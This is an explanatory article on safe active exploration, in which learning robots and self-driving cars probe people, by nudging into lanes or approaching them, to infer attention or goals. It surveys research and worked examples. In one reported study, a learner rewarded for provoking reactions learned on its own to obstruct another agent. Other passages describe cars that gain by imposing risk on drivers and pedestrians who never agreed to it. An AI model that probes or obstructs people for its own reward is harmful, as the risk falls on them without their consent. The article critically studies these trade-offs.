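# Safe active exploration by learning agents among people and other agents

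## What a probe is and how it can cause harm

Safe active exploration is the problem of how a machine can learn by acting when the people and machines around it react to what it does. A robot car waiting to merge cannot tell directly whether the driver in the next lane is paying attention, but it can find out by edging towards the lane. An attentive driver slows down or speeds up, while a driver looking at a phone carries on as before. Such a move is a probe, an action that an agent chooses at least partly because another agent's reaction to it will be informative. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, so the driver and the car are both agents. The reaction that provides the information can also hurt someone.

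Engineers disagree about whether and how machines should probe people. Some favour probing because they think a car that has identified what sort of driver it faces will drive more safely. Others would allow it but subtract a penalty from the machine's score for any harm, or set a limit on harm that applies however high the score. Still others would have machines learn what they need without probing people.

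### Learning by acting

Most of this work builds on reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step the agent finds itself in a state (for a car, the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it) and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes that total as

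$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. The choice of $\gamma$ matters more than it may seem. With steps of a tenth of a second and $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent in effect plans about two seconds ahead.

A new agent does not know which actions bring reward. If it always repeats the best one it has found, it may never find a better one, so it has to explore. The crudest way is to act at random now and then. Under epsilon-greedy, the agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it takes a random one. Boltzmann exploration also picks at random but favours actions with higher estimated reward. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) lists both among the most common strategies in the field and compares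 them with exploration directed by information.

Random exploration is harmless in a video game, but a car that chose its steering ten times a second, and chose at random one time in ten ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), would make one random movement every second on average. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test worlds from the AI company DeepMind, point out that such random actions do not guarantee safety. They define the safe exploration problem as building agents that respect safety constraints both during and after learning. This is difficult because an agent that does not yet understand its surroundings cannot predict what its actions will do.

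In active exploration, the agent picks the action it expects to learn the most from, instead of acting at random. It therefore needs fewer disruptive actions, but those actions are not necessarily milder. For example, an actively exploring car may move into the next lane because someone is in it and it can learn from their reaction, whereas a randomly exploring car would do so only by accident.

### Beliefs and information gain

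What the car wants to learn about is the other driver's hidden state, the facts about that driver which its sensors cannot observe, such as attention, intention or driving style. Call it $\phi$. The car's belief is a probability for each possible value of $\phi$, given the history $h_t$ of everything it has seen and done so far:

$$b_t(\phi) = P(\phi \mid h_t)$$

Bayes' rule gives the new belief after each observation. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, whose robot car nudges into lanes to test drivers, use it in this form, written here in full:

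$$b_{t+1}(\phi) = \frac{P(u_H \mid x_t, u_R, \phi)\, b_t(\phi)}{\sum_{\phi'} P(u_H \mid x_t, u_R, \phi')\, b_t(\phi')}$$

Here $x_t$ is the visible situation, $u_R$ is the robot's action and $u_H$ is what the human does in response. $P(u_H \mid x_t, u_R, \phi)$ is the reaction model, the robot's estimate of how a person with hidden state $\phi$ will respond to each of its actions. The robot multiplies the old probability of each hidden state by how well that state predicts the reaction, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

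As an invented example, suppose the car initially assigns equal probability to the driver being attentive or distracted. An attentive driver slows for a nudge with probability 0.9, and a distracted one with probability 0.2. If the driver slows, the probability that the driver is attentive rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If the driver does not slow, it falls to 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11.

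Entropy measures how unsure a belief is. It is zero when one hidden state has probability one, and it is highest when all are equally likely:

$$H(b) = -\sum_{\phi} b(\phi)\log_2 b(\phi)$$

Information gain is the fall in entropy that the robot expects from an action, averaged over the reactions it might get:

$$IG(u_R) = H(b_t) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(b_{t+1})\right]$$

In the example, the entropy starts at 1 bit. It drops to 0.68 if the driver slows, which happens 55 per cent of the time, and to 0.50 otherwise, for an average of 0.60. The nudge has an information gain of 0.40 bits. If the car instead stays in its lane and both kinds of driver cruise along in the same way, the reaction model assigns that behaviour the same probability for each kind, so the gain is zero.

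A robot that only watches people may not learn their goals, because people with different goals can act the same way. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) give a kitchen example in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*. A cook making pancakes and a cook making muffins both begin by mixing batter, so a robot that watches the mixing learns nothing about which dish is coming. The paper defines a critical decision point as a state in which people with different goals would take different next actions. Its robot scores each state by summing the differences between the predicted actions for every pair of goals, then steers the person towards states with high scores.

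The formula for information gain contains no term for injury. A gentle nudge and a violent swerve get the same score if they separate attentive from distracted drivers equally well, and the swerve may well separate them better. The earlier *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (Shu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) trained a learner whose only reward was the change it caused in its own summary of another agent's mind, $\lVert m^t - m^{t-1} \rVert^2$, where $m^t$ is a list of numbers computed from the other agent's behaviour so far. In one task the learner pulled a block out of a wall to see whether the other agent would take the new gap. Learners trained this way predicted the other agent's moves in unfamiliar layouts better than learners that only watched or probed at random. But the experiments used only grid worlds and a number-sorting task, and the agents being probed were rule-following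 programs, which can't be injured. Rewarding a learner for causing as much change in behaviour as possible would be alarming if it were probing people.

An agent can probe without an explicit information term. If it could compute the best policy under a hidden state, it would probe exactly when the benefit to its later actions outweighed the downsides of probing. This calculation is intractable in all but small problems, so designers add information gain by hand. A policy with memory can also learn to probe from training alone. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that such policies do not usually plan to gather information, but that the behaviour can arise when the agent has learned across many related tasks. A machine may therefore probe people even if nobody programmed it to.

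### Probing an object and probing a person

Robots often probe objects, and this is mostly uncontroversial. In *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026), a robot has to tidy every movable object onto a mat without knowing which ones move. Its planner records whether the robot has checked each object and whether the object turned out to be movable. Before the robot picks up an unchecked object, the planner inserts a push. Until the push happens, the plan assumes that the object will move. If it doesn't, the robot changes the rest of the plan and doesn't need to push it again. This works because the push leaves the object itself unchanged.

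When a robot probes a human driver, she may brake or swerve in traffic, and her reaction continues to have effects after the robot has recorded it. The simplest models of exploration leave out such effects by design. In a bandit problem, the standard textbook case, the agent collects information without otherwise affecting its surroundings. A robot pushing a box comes fairly close to this.

A probe can also change the person being probed. Sadigh and colleagues assume that a driver's style stays fixed during an encounter, and Ghose and colleagues assume that nobody switches goals mid-task. These assumptions are reasonable for a short interaction, but they prevent either robot from representing a change that its own probe has caused. Shu and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the other agent always reveals its skills and intentions truthfully. People who notice that robot cars test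 them have good reason to mislead the cars, and a driver who wants to keep her place could learn to look distracted.

Probing people also raises a problem of consent. Some exploration is dangerous only to the explorer. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) considers a robot choosing among paths that differ in information and physical risk, where a failure cuts the robot's own run short. The robot's owner can decide how much risk to accept. But a car that nudges into a lane puts part of the risk on a stranger who has not agreed to a test and will probably never learn that one took place. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept such probes, and they warn that people "might not always react positively to being probed".

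Finally, nobody can rerun the encounter the way researchers can rerun a simulation. In one of Leike and colleagues' test worlds, a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island. If it touches water, it breaks and the episode ends, but the next episode starts with an intact robot. They trained each agent for a million steps in episodes of at most 100 steps, so every agent started over at least 10,000 times. Their suite also leaves out problems with several agents, which they found harder to express in a grid. Much of what researchers know about exploration comes from settings like this, where a reset undoes any mistake and no other people or agents are present.

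### Routes from a probe to an injury

The simplest way a probe can cause harm is through physical contact. Suppose a robot car edges over the lane marking to see whether a driver will yield, but she is reading a message and the two cars touch. The sign that she is distracted is that she doesn't react, and the gap between the cars shrinks while the robot car waits for a reaction. It therefore has to break off before it is sure she is distracted, because if it waits until it is sure, it will be too late to avoid contact.

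A probe can also injure someone without touching them, by startling them. A worker soldering at a bench could jerk back from a robot arm and burn a hand on the iron, even if the arm never came within reach. In *Expectable Motion Unit* (Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues, 2021), 29 people solved a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm repeatedly approached them, stopping between 0 and 25 centimetres from the tablet. They showed signs of startle and surprise much more often on the first approach, which they did not expect, than on later ones. In a follow-up with eleven people, the arm slowed down as it came closer, and the signs were rare at most distances. At the nearest stop, however, with the arm moving at 3 centimetres per second, one observer counted them in 25 per cent of approaches and the other in 50 per cent.

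The rate of movements that could hurt anyone must be lower than these figures, because the observers counted raised eyebrows and widened eyes along with jerking shoulders. The arm was also following a schedule rather than probing. Still, the result about first approaches is a concern for probing, because a robot has most to learn about a person it has never met, and that person is least prepared for what it does.

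A probe may injure someone the robot was not probing. Suppose a robot car nudges toward the next lane to see how the driver there responds. She brakes hard, and a van runs into the back of her car. United States rules cover this crash even though the robot car touched nothing. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, an automated vehicle counts as involved in a crash if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed to another vehicle's impact. Companies must report the serious cases within five days. However, the order requires a report only if there is a physical impact, so companies need not report a probe that forces a driver to brake hard but causes no collision. The formula for information gain also leaves out the van, because it measures only uncertainty about the driver being probed.

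A probe can also cause harm later by changing how people drive. Sadigh and colleagues raise the possibility that a defensive driver becomes more aggressive when the robot probes her, but they mention this as a limitation of their model and did not measure it. For example, after a month of robot cars edging into her lane, a commuter might start closing the gap whenever she sees one. The next car to try would then meet a driver more dangerous than the one its designers studied. An agent that plans two seconds ahead gives almost no weight to this later harm, which may affect a different car from the one that caused it.

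Finally, a probe that is harmless in itself can lead the robot to a wrong conclusion, and acting on that conclusion can cause harm. Suppose a driver brakes just after a robot car's nudge because a dog has run towards the road. The car infers that she is letting it in and pulls across. She sees the dog turn back, accelerates and hits the side of the car. Bayes' rule gives no protection against such mistakes if the robot's model of drivers' reactions is wrong, and only partial protection if the model is right. In the numerical example above, a driver who slows down still has an 18% chance of being distracted.

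### A merging example

An invented example shows both the benefit and the danger of a probe. A robot car is trying to merge in front of another car, whose driver it believes is attentive with probability 0.7 and distracted with probability 0.3. It can wait for a clear gap, which takes 10 seconds and carries no risk, or it can nudge in. If the driver is attentive, the nudge works and the merge takes 4 seconds in all. If the driver is distracted, the car has to back off and try again, which takes 12 seconds, and there is a 0.01 probability of a crash.

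| Other driver | Probability | Time if the car waits | Time if it nudges | Crash risk if it nudges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.7 | 10 s | 4 s | 0 |
| Distracted | 0.3 | 10 s | 12 s | 0.01 |

The average time with a nudge is

$$0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 12 = 6.4 \text{ seconds},$$

which saves 3.6 seconds compared with waiting. The probability of a crash is

$$0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.003,$$

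or about one crash in every 333 merges.

Nudging saves the car 6 seconds each time the other driver is attentive. When the driver is distracted, it takes 2 seconds longer than waiting, and all of the crashes involve distracted drivers. The car nudges them only because it cannot tell beforehand which drivers are distracted. The example also understates the harm a probe can cause, since it counts only direct contact and leaves out the effects on the van behind, the commuter's temper and the dog.

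If the reward measures only merging time, the car will always nudge, because 6.4 seconds is less than 10 and the reward doesn't count crashes. A fleet making a thousand such merges a day would save an hour of waiting and could expect three crashes.

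## The case for probing: it can make interaction safer

The car in the merging example could always wait ten seconds for a clear gap, but on a crowded road or in a busy corridor, a gap may never come. Supporters of probing argue that a robot that only waits and watches will either get stuck there or misjudge someone and make a dangerous move. If they are right, designers should compare the risk of a nudge with the risks of never nudging.

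### Robots that freeze

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the freezing robot problem. Once a robot's surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours even though a usable path typically exists.

The problem comes from the usual way of planning, which predicts each person's path separately and keeps the robot away from everywhere they might be. That area grows the further ahead the robot predicts. If the robot knows someone's walking speed only to within half a metre per second either way, four seconds from now that person could be anywhere along a four-metre stretch, and a few such stretches fill a corridor.

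Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that a robot could freeze even if it knew everyone's path exactly. Suppose several people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder. Their predicted paths leave no opening, so the robot has to go round the whole group, even if they would let it through. People make room when someone approaches, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed can never find an opening that appears only because the robot is coming. The robot's evasive moves can also be dangerous. In one run in a cafeteria, a robot hit the wall while trying to get out of people's way.

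Trautman collected data on 488 robot runs in a Caltech dining hall during peak hours. His planner predicted the paths of the robot and the people together, and gave more weight to combinations in which they all made room for one another. The best version also allowed for people heading to several possible destinations. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, it did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

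This is good evidence, from real crowds, that a robot is safer if it takes account of its own effect on people. But Trautman's robot relied on people generally making room, and did not probe to find out which of them would. To justify probing, one also has to show that people differ in ways that matter and that the robot can't tell them apart by watching.

### Cars that always yield

A cautious robot may also get stuck because people learn that it is cautious. The review *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022) describes most self-driving cars as always giving way to other road users. Pedestrians who know this can step out in front of them every time. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* points out that pedestrians know the car won't be drunk or distracted. If everyone on a busy street acted on this knowledge, the car would never move.

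A short calculation shows how small a risk would deter them. Suppose that waiting for the car costs a pedestrian $T$, a collision would cost her $C$, and the car fails to yield with probability $q$. She does better by stepping out whenever

$$qC < T$$

If $q$ is zero, she should always step out. If waiting takes 5 seconds and she would give up 50,000 seconds (about 14 hours) to avoid a collision, she should wait once $q$ exceeds 1 in 10,000. Most people would give up much more than 14 hours to avoid being hit, so they should wait even when $q$ is much smaller.

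Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, worked this out as a game with many turns. In their model, which they call Sequential Chicken, a car and a pedestrian approach the same crossing point along two rows of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to advance one square or two. Delay costs each of them a little and a collision costs both of them a lot. They can't steer, and they can't communicate except through their speed. If the car has $y$ squares left at turn $t$ and the pedestrian has $x$, the value of their position depends on the four positions that could come next:

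$$v_t(y, x) = V\left(\left[\,v_{t+1}(y - i,\ x - j)\,\right]_{i,\,j \in \{1, 2\}}\right)$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the numbers of squares that the car and the pedestrian advance on this turn. $V$ is what the players can expect from that single turn at equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone. Working backwards from the crossing point gives the probability with which each side should slow down at every position. A car that plays this game optimally sometimes refuses to yield, and in a very small share of encounters it hits someone. Some pedestrians wait because of this risk.

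The size of the threat depends on how people weigh time against collisions, and the same group's experiments gave very different results on this. When pairs of volunteers walked towards each other in a laboratory, they behaved as if a collision were only as bad as a delay of about 3 seconds. In virtual reality, facing a simulated car, they behaved as if almost no time saving could justify a collision. The review attributes the laboratory result to the safe and competitive setting. If the virtual-reality result is closer to the truth, the ordinary chance of a skid or a sensor fault may already deter many pedestrians without any deliberate threat. The evidence that people will exploit cautious cars is also weaker than the argument implies. The review cites a questionnaire, a video analysis and a theoretical model, and only the video analysis examined what people did.

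Nobody proposes running pedestrians over on purpose, which the review calls unethical and says the law might treat as premeditated killing. The equations also work with milder penalties if the car imposes them more often, such as sounding its horn, spraying water or driving close enough to make someone uncomfortable. Edging forward already does some of this, so a single movement can both test a person and put pressure on them.

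The two purposes can conflict, though. If a car tests people and backs off from anyone who seems distracted, a pedestrian who wants to cross first only has to stare at her phone. Probing therefore protects a car from exploitation only if people can't fake what it tests for. The review recommends watching first. The researchers used recordings of real road crossings to list 74 features of an encounter, such as head turns and steps into the road. They concluded that a car should drive normally until it has observed about seven to ten of these features, and only then start to negotiate.

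### When watching gives the wrong answer

Another weakness of watching is that the robot's own presence can distort what it sees. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulated a robot car with another car following it along a two-lane highway. Both began at 20 metres per second, 100 metres apart. A program that imitates human driving controlled the following car, and its preferred speed was 25 metres per second. The robot car initially gave equal probability to 30 possible values for this preferred speed.

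After 50 seconds, a robot car that only watched the driver behind it estimated that driver's preferred speed at 19.86 metres per second. This was about the robot's own speed, because it never gave the driver a chance to go faster. Watching for longer at the same speed would probably not have helped. A second version alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing, in which it chose the actions it expected to shift its belief the most. Its estimate was 23.56 metres per second, much nearer the truth.

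The example shows why watching can fail, but the mistake that probing corrects here affects efficiency. Wang and colleagues used the result to decide which drivers to move into the faster lane. They classed a driver as fast if the estimated preferred speed was above 23 metres per second, and the robot car then slowed down in front of that driver to encourage a lane change. For safety, the more important hidden state is attention, which the first probing cars tested.

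### A car that tests drivers' attention

Most current work on probing drivers goes back to the 2016 paper by Sadigh and colleagues. Their car plans by comparing sequences of its own steering and acceleration over a short period ahead. For each sequence, and for each kind of driver $\phi$ it might be facing, it predicts the driver's best response:

$$u_H^{*}(x_0, u_R, \phi) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H^{\phi}(x_0, u_R, u_H)$$

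$R_H^{\phi}$ is the total reward for a driver of this kind, which depends on things like speed, staying in lane and avoiding other cars. The car then calculates how each response would change its belief and chooses the sequence of actions that should leave that belief with the least entropy. It takes the first action, observes what happens and plans again.

To improve a plan, the car needs to know how a small change in its own movement would alter the driver's response. At the driver's best response, the slope of her reward is zero, and differentiating that condition gives

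$$\frac{\partial u_H^{*}}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

This makes the search fast enough to run almost in real time, but it relies on the unrealistic assumption that the driver knows in advance everything the robot car will do over the planning period.

Sadigh and colleagues inferred the reward functions from people driving in a simulator, using inverse reinforcement learning, which finds rewards that would explain observed behaviour. They then adjusted the weights by hand so that the modelled distracted driver cares less about collisions than the attentive one. Real distracted drivers care about collisions as much as anyone but haven't looked up, and when they do look up they may brake hard. The model doesn't account for this late, violent reaction.

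Because information gain takes no account of injury, Sadigh and colleagues add a second term:

$$r_R = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

The goal term $r_{\text{goal}}$ covers the car's ordinary driving aims, including avoiding collisions, and $\lambda$ sets their weight relative to information gain. When there are only two kinds of driver, the car can never gain more than one bit, so with a large enough $\lambda$ a collision it foresees will always outweigh what it could learn. The goal term doesn't account for collisions the car fails to foresee. It is also hard to choose $\lambda$. The nudge in the earlier example had an information gain of 0.40 bits. If that nudge lowers the goal term by 2 points, the car will make it whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.2, a threshold that has no obvious connection with an acceptable risk of injury. Sadigh and colleagues chose their value by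 experiment.

Optimizing this objective produced three probes that no one had programmed. On a highway, the car nudged into the next driver's lane. It braked slightly in front of another driver to see whether she would keep her distance. At an intersection, it inched forward to see whether the other driver would slow down. In simulation, a car that only watched sometimes classified distracted drivers as attentive. This mistake matters most for safety because the car might then pull out in front of someone who has not seen it.

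The researchers then tried the probes on eight people aged 21 to 26, each with at least two years of driving experience. The participants used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. In some drives they had to watch the road and avoid collisions, and in others they played a game on a phone. Each person encountered both a car that probed and a car that only watched. Compared with the watching car, the probing car assigned a higher probability of attentiveness to attentive drivers and a lower one to distracted drivers. Averaged over both cars, the probability was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones.

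The car also changed its behaviour as it learned. When the driver was distracted, it moved back into its own lane after the nudge and braked less hard in front of her. At the intersection, it stopped and even reversed to make space. The main safety argument is that a car that has identified a distracted driver can keep out of her way for the rest of the encounter.

However, the experiment measured the car's estimates of drivers' attention and did not compare numbers of collisions or near misses. It shows that probing improves those estimates, but not whether the improvement outweighs the danger of probing. Eight young drivers who knew they could not be hurt are also a weak guide to behaviour on a road. The differences were highly statistically significant, but this seems to come from taking many readings per drive, which can't make up for having so few people.

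Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn that probing could make a defensive driver aggressive. They also say that they do not know how best to balance gathering information against other goals, and that accurate reward functions for each kind of driver may be hard to obtain. They end by saying that "exploring safely will be of crucial importance".

In a later and broader paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) combined probing with deliberate influence. Their car could get a person to change lanes, or could reverse at an intersection so that the other car would go first. They found that probing improved efficiency as well as estimation. They also observed that cars which treat people as moving obstacles drive defensively and are hard for others to read, although they called this style physically safe. So even the inventors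 of probing at first claimed mainly that it makes cars better informed and more efficient.

### Probing only when the answer matters

A car that is rewarded for gathering information will do so even when it has no use for the information. If it is about to leave the highway, it doesn't need to know whether the driver in the next lane is paying attention, but a nudge would still earn the reward by reducing its uncertainty. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) avoids this problem by dropping the reward for information.

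Their method belongs to dual control, a branch of control engineering that goes back to a 1960 paper by A. A. Feldbaum. An action has a dual effect if it can change both the physical situation and the controller's uncertainty. Explicit dual control adds a term for information to the objective, as Sadigh and colleagues do. Implicit dual control leaves the objective unchanged, but its planning accounts for the fact that the robot will know more when it makes later decisions.

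Suppose a car is stuck behind a slower one. Overtaking carries a penalty of 2 if the other driver is attentive and 20 if she is distracted, including the risk of a crash. Staying behind carries a penalty of 8. A small probe carries a penalty of 1 and shows for certain whether she is attentive or distracted.

| Probability that she is attentive | Overtake at once | Stay behind | Probe, then decide |
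|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19.1 | 8 | 8.7 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 8 | 3.3 |

The probe is the cheapest choice only in the middle row, where the car is unsure and the answer would change what it does. If the car were about to turn off, the answer would change nothing and the probe would be a pure waste at any probability. Implicit dual control makes this comparison at every step by means of the Bellman equation, which defines the lowest cost still to come from a situation $x$ and a belief $b$:

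$$V_k(x, b) = \min_{u_R}\left\{ \ell(x, u_R) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_{k+1}(x', b')\right] \right\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the immediate cost of an action, and $x'$ and $b'$ are the situation and belief that follow it. A probe raises $\ell$ but can lower the second part, because the sharper belief $b'$ leads to better decisions. A planner that assumes its belief won't change accounts only for the increase in $\ell$.

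Since the exact equation is usually too hard to solve, Hu and Fisac approximate it with a scenario tree. The tree starts at the present moment and branches into a few sampled possibilities for the driver's hidden state and for random disturbances. At each node, the planner predicts the driver's reaction to the robot's action, computes the resulting belief, and branches again. The probabilities of the branches depend on what the robot does, so the planner can account for how well each action would distinguish between the possible hidden states. The number of branches grows exponentially, so the tree stops branching after a few steps, and each branch then continues as a single line along which the robot learns nothing new. The planner finds the best set of actions for the whole tree, carries out the first one, and plans again.

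Hu and Fisac compared this implicit planner with four others on simulated highways and intersections. One of the four probed explicitly, with a carefully tuned reward for information, and the other three did not probe. They ran 100 trials of each planner at each of several levels of caution. Both probing planners had low collision rates, but the implicit one consistently drove more efficiently. Its collision rate stayed below 15 per cent even at its least cautious setting, and it balanced safety and performance better than the planners that did not probe.

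Individual trials show where the advantage came from. In one, the robot car approached a driver along the middle of the road, which revealed the driver's preferred lane and left room to escape. When the driver's preference switched after 6 seconds, the car turned sharply and avoided a crash. All three planners that did not probe collided, like the unsafe robot in the original argument. In another trial, the implicit planner overtook within 6 seconds. One of the other planners, like the frozen robot in that argument, was still stuck behind the other car after 10 seconds because it had not learned that the driver was willing to make room.

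This is more direct evidence than the 2016 study provides, because it counts collisions, but it should be read cautiously. A rate just under 15 per cent would mean a crash in about one trial in seven, which would be intolerable on a road. The planners also used soft constraints. A hard constraint rules out any plan that ends in a collision, which leaves the planner with no plan if they all do. A soft constraint only penalises such plans, so the planner always has one but can't guarantee that it is safe. Hu and Fisac point out that designers could add a safety filter to provide that guarantee.

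The simulated drivers were also unusually easy to predict. Their behaviour came from the same game-theoretic method that the planner used to model them, so the planner's reaction model was close to correct by design. The implicit planner was also too slow to run in real time. On a desktop computer, it took an average of 0.48 seconds to plan each 0.2-second step of the simulation. With two other cars and a pedestrian, it took about 4 seconds. This delay matters because a robot is most likely to freeze in crowded places.

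### Rewarding reactions for their own sake

The learner that Shu and colleagues trained in 2018 shows what can happen when the objective pays for reactions themselves. Its only reward was the change it caused in its summary of another agent's mind. The difference from Sadigh and colleagues' reward looks small but has large effects. If a robot collects its information gain step by step, the terms in between cancel:

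$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\left[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\right] = H(b_0) - H(b_N) \le H(b_0)$$

The robot's total reward for reducing its uncertainty can't exceed the uncertainty it began with, so once it knows what sort of driver it faces, another nudge adds nothing to that reward. By contrast, Shu and colleagues' reward uses squared changes, which do not cancel, so a learner that makes someone turn left, then right, then left again is rewarded each time.

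In a maze, Shu and colleagues' learner first learned to put one door in the other agent's way. Later it timed two doors so that the agent had to go back and forth for the tools to open them. Eventually it also blocked the agent for a while before the last door. As a result, the other agent finished its tasks within the time limit less often. Nobody had told the learner to obstruct, and the researchers took the obstruction as a sign that the reward was working.

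Probing produced useful knowledge. The researchers tested this knowledge by having the learner carry out the other agent's tasks itself in layouts it had never seen. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Task | Learned to probe | Probed at random | Only watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past a wall | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Crossing a maze | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Joining coloured blocks | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
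| Sorting numbers | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0 |

Learners that only watched did badly on all four tasks, which supports active exploration in general. In the sorting task, however, random changes taught the learner almost as much as the most provocative ones it could find, so heavy provocation is not always necessary. A robot car with this kind of reward would have an incentive to keep testing a driver long after it had learned enough to pass her safely.

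### Groups and several possible reactions

Sadigh and colleagues' car tested one driver at a time. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to crowds. Its robot moves among people and estimates each person's personality on three scales, with the long-term aim of helping to diagnose autism. The robot adds up the information gain for everyone it can see and subtracts penalties for leaving its route or coming too close to someone. In simulation, it headed for strangers because it had little left to learn about people it had already met.

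The robot with the reward for information cut its average error by 29.2 per cent and its uncertainty by 79.9 per cent compared with the same robot without that reward. With a single person in a ring-shaped corridor, the final entropy fell from 4.08 to 0.05, which is close to certainty, but the error only halved. Part of the remaining error may arise because the robot chooses from a fixed list of representative personalities. Still, probing made the robot far more confident than its accuracy justified, and in a car such confidence could lead to the misjudgement that probing is supposed to prevent.

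The benefit also shrank as the crowd grew. With 100 people in the corridor, the error was 1.85 with probing and 2.13 without, because people in a dense crowd constantly react to one another and the robot can learn a lot by watching. This weakens the link between probing and the freezing robot problem, since dense crowds are where robots freeze. The robot hit no one in the simulations, with or without probing, so the simulations can't show whether probing prevents collisions. But probing did bring the robot closer to people. With one person in the corridor, the two came near each other 2,029 times with probing and 82 times without. Ji and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off with comfort and adjust the robot's settings to make it less aggressive.

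*Active Probing with Multimodal Predictions for Motion Planning* (Gadginmath, Nawaz and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of the early planners. A driver who sees a car edging in may brake or speed up, and a planner that averages the two reactions will wrongly expect her to hold her speed. Multimodal prediction instead gives each possible reaction its own probability, and the planner can then probe to find out which to expect. The planner in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) also separates the ways in which a driver can carry out the same intention. For example, she can yield by slowing gradually or by braking suddenly, and the difference matters to anyone driving behind her.

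Gadginmath and colleagues also set a risk threshold above which their car will not probe. The 2016 design had no such limit, so its car could in principle make a dangerous nudge if that would yield enough information. But Gadginmath and colleagues' car has to estimate the risk before it probes, when it has the least information about the driver.

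## The case for pricing harm: penalties in the reward

Some engineers would let the learner choose its own probes but subtract a penalty from its reward whenever something unsafe happens. The learner then weighs harm against everything else that affects its reward and works out which probes are still worth making. If the penalty is large enough, the learner should drop the dangerous probes and find gentler ones without anyone having to design them.

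*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) argues that a separate limit on harm just gives the designer another number to get right, and that instead "we should simply aim to have a better reward function". It appeals to the reward hypothesis, the idea that a single number, added up over time, can express any goal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests measuring both crashes and quick journeys in money. Government agencies already put a money value on risks to life when they weigh them against spending. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars.

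Learning agents penalised for collisions pick up some caution that nobody programmed. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by self-play, in which all the moving cars run the same policy and learn from one another. The reward penalised collisions but not driving over a stop line. The cars still learned to stop at stop signs when another vehicle was coming, though they did not always do so. The researchers watched 117 recordings of stop-sign violations, and in 14 per cent of them the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

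Gigaflow, an earlier and larger self-play system with similar rewards, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. This is strong evidence that penalising collisions can produce careful driving among cars that all learned together, but weaker evidence about how they would drive around people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that reward-maximising policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans.

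### The penalty that stops a probe

In the merging example, a nudge takes 6.4 seconds on average, waiting takes 10 seconds, and the nudge has a 0.003 probability of causing a crash. Let $P$ be the penalty for a crash, measured in seconds of delay. The car will nudge as long as

$$6.4 + 0.003P < 10, \quad\text{that is,}\quad P < \frac{3.6}{0.003} = 1{,}200$$

So the car stops nudging once the penalty for a crash exceeds 1,200 seconds (20 minutes) of delay. With any smaller penalty, such as 1,100 seconds, it nudges at every merge, just as it did with no penalty.

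Pricing a crash in money would put the penalty far above this threshold. Suppose an hour of delay is worth 20 dollars and one merging crash in a thousand kills someone. At 11.6 million dollars per death, the average crash costs 11,600 dollars in deaths alone. That equals 580 hours of delay, or about 2.1 million seconds, which is about 1,700 times the penalty needed to stop the nudge.

The threshold also depends on what the car believes about the other driver. If she is distracted with probability $q$, the nudge saves $6 - 8q$ seconds on average and crashes with probability $0.01q$, so the threshold is

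$$P^{*} = \frac{6 - 8q}{0.01q}$$

This gives 1,200 seconds when $q$ is 0.3, 5,200 when $q$ is 0.1, and 59,200 when $q$ is 0.01. With a penalty of 5,000 seconds, the car would nudge a driver who is distracted with probability 0.1 and wait for one who is distracted with probability 0.3. The penalty therefore gives the car a reason to look for signs that the driver is paying attention before it moves.

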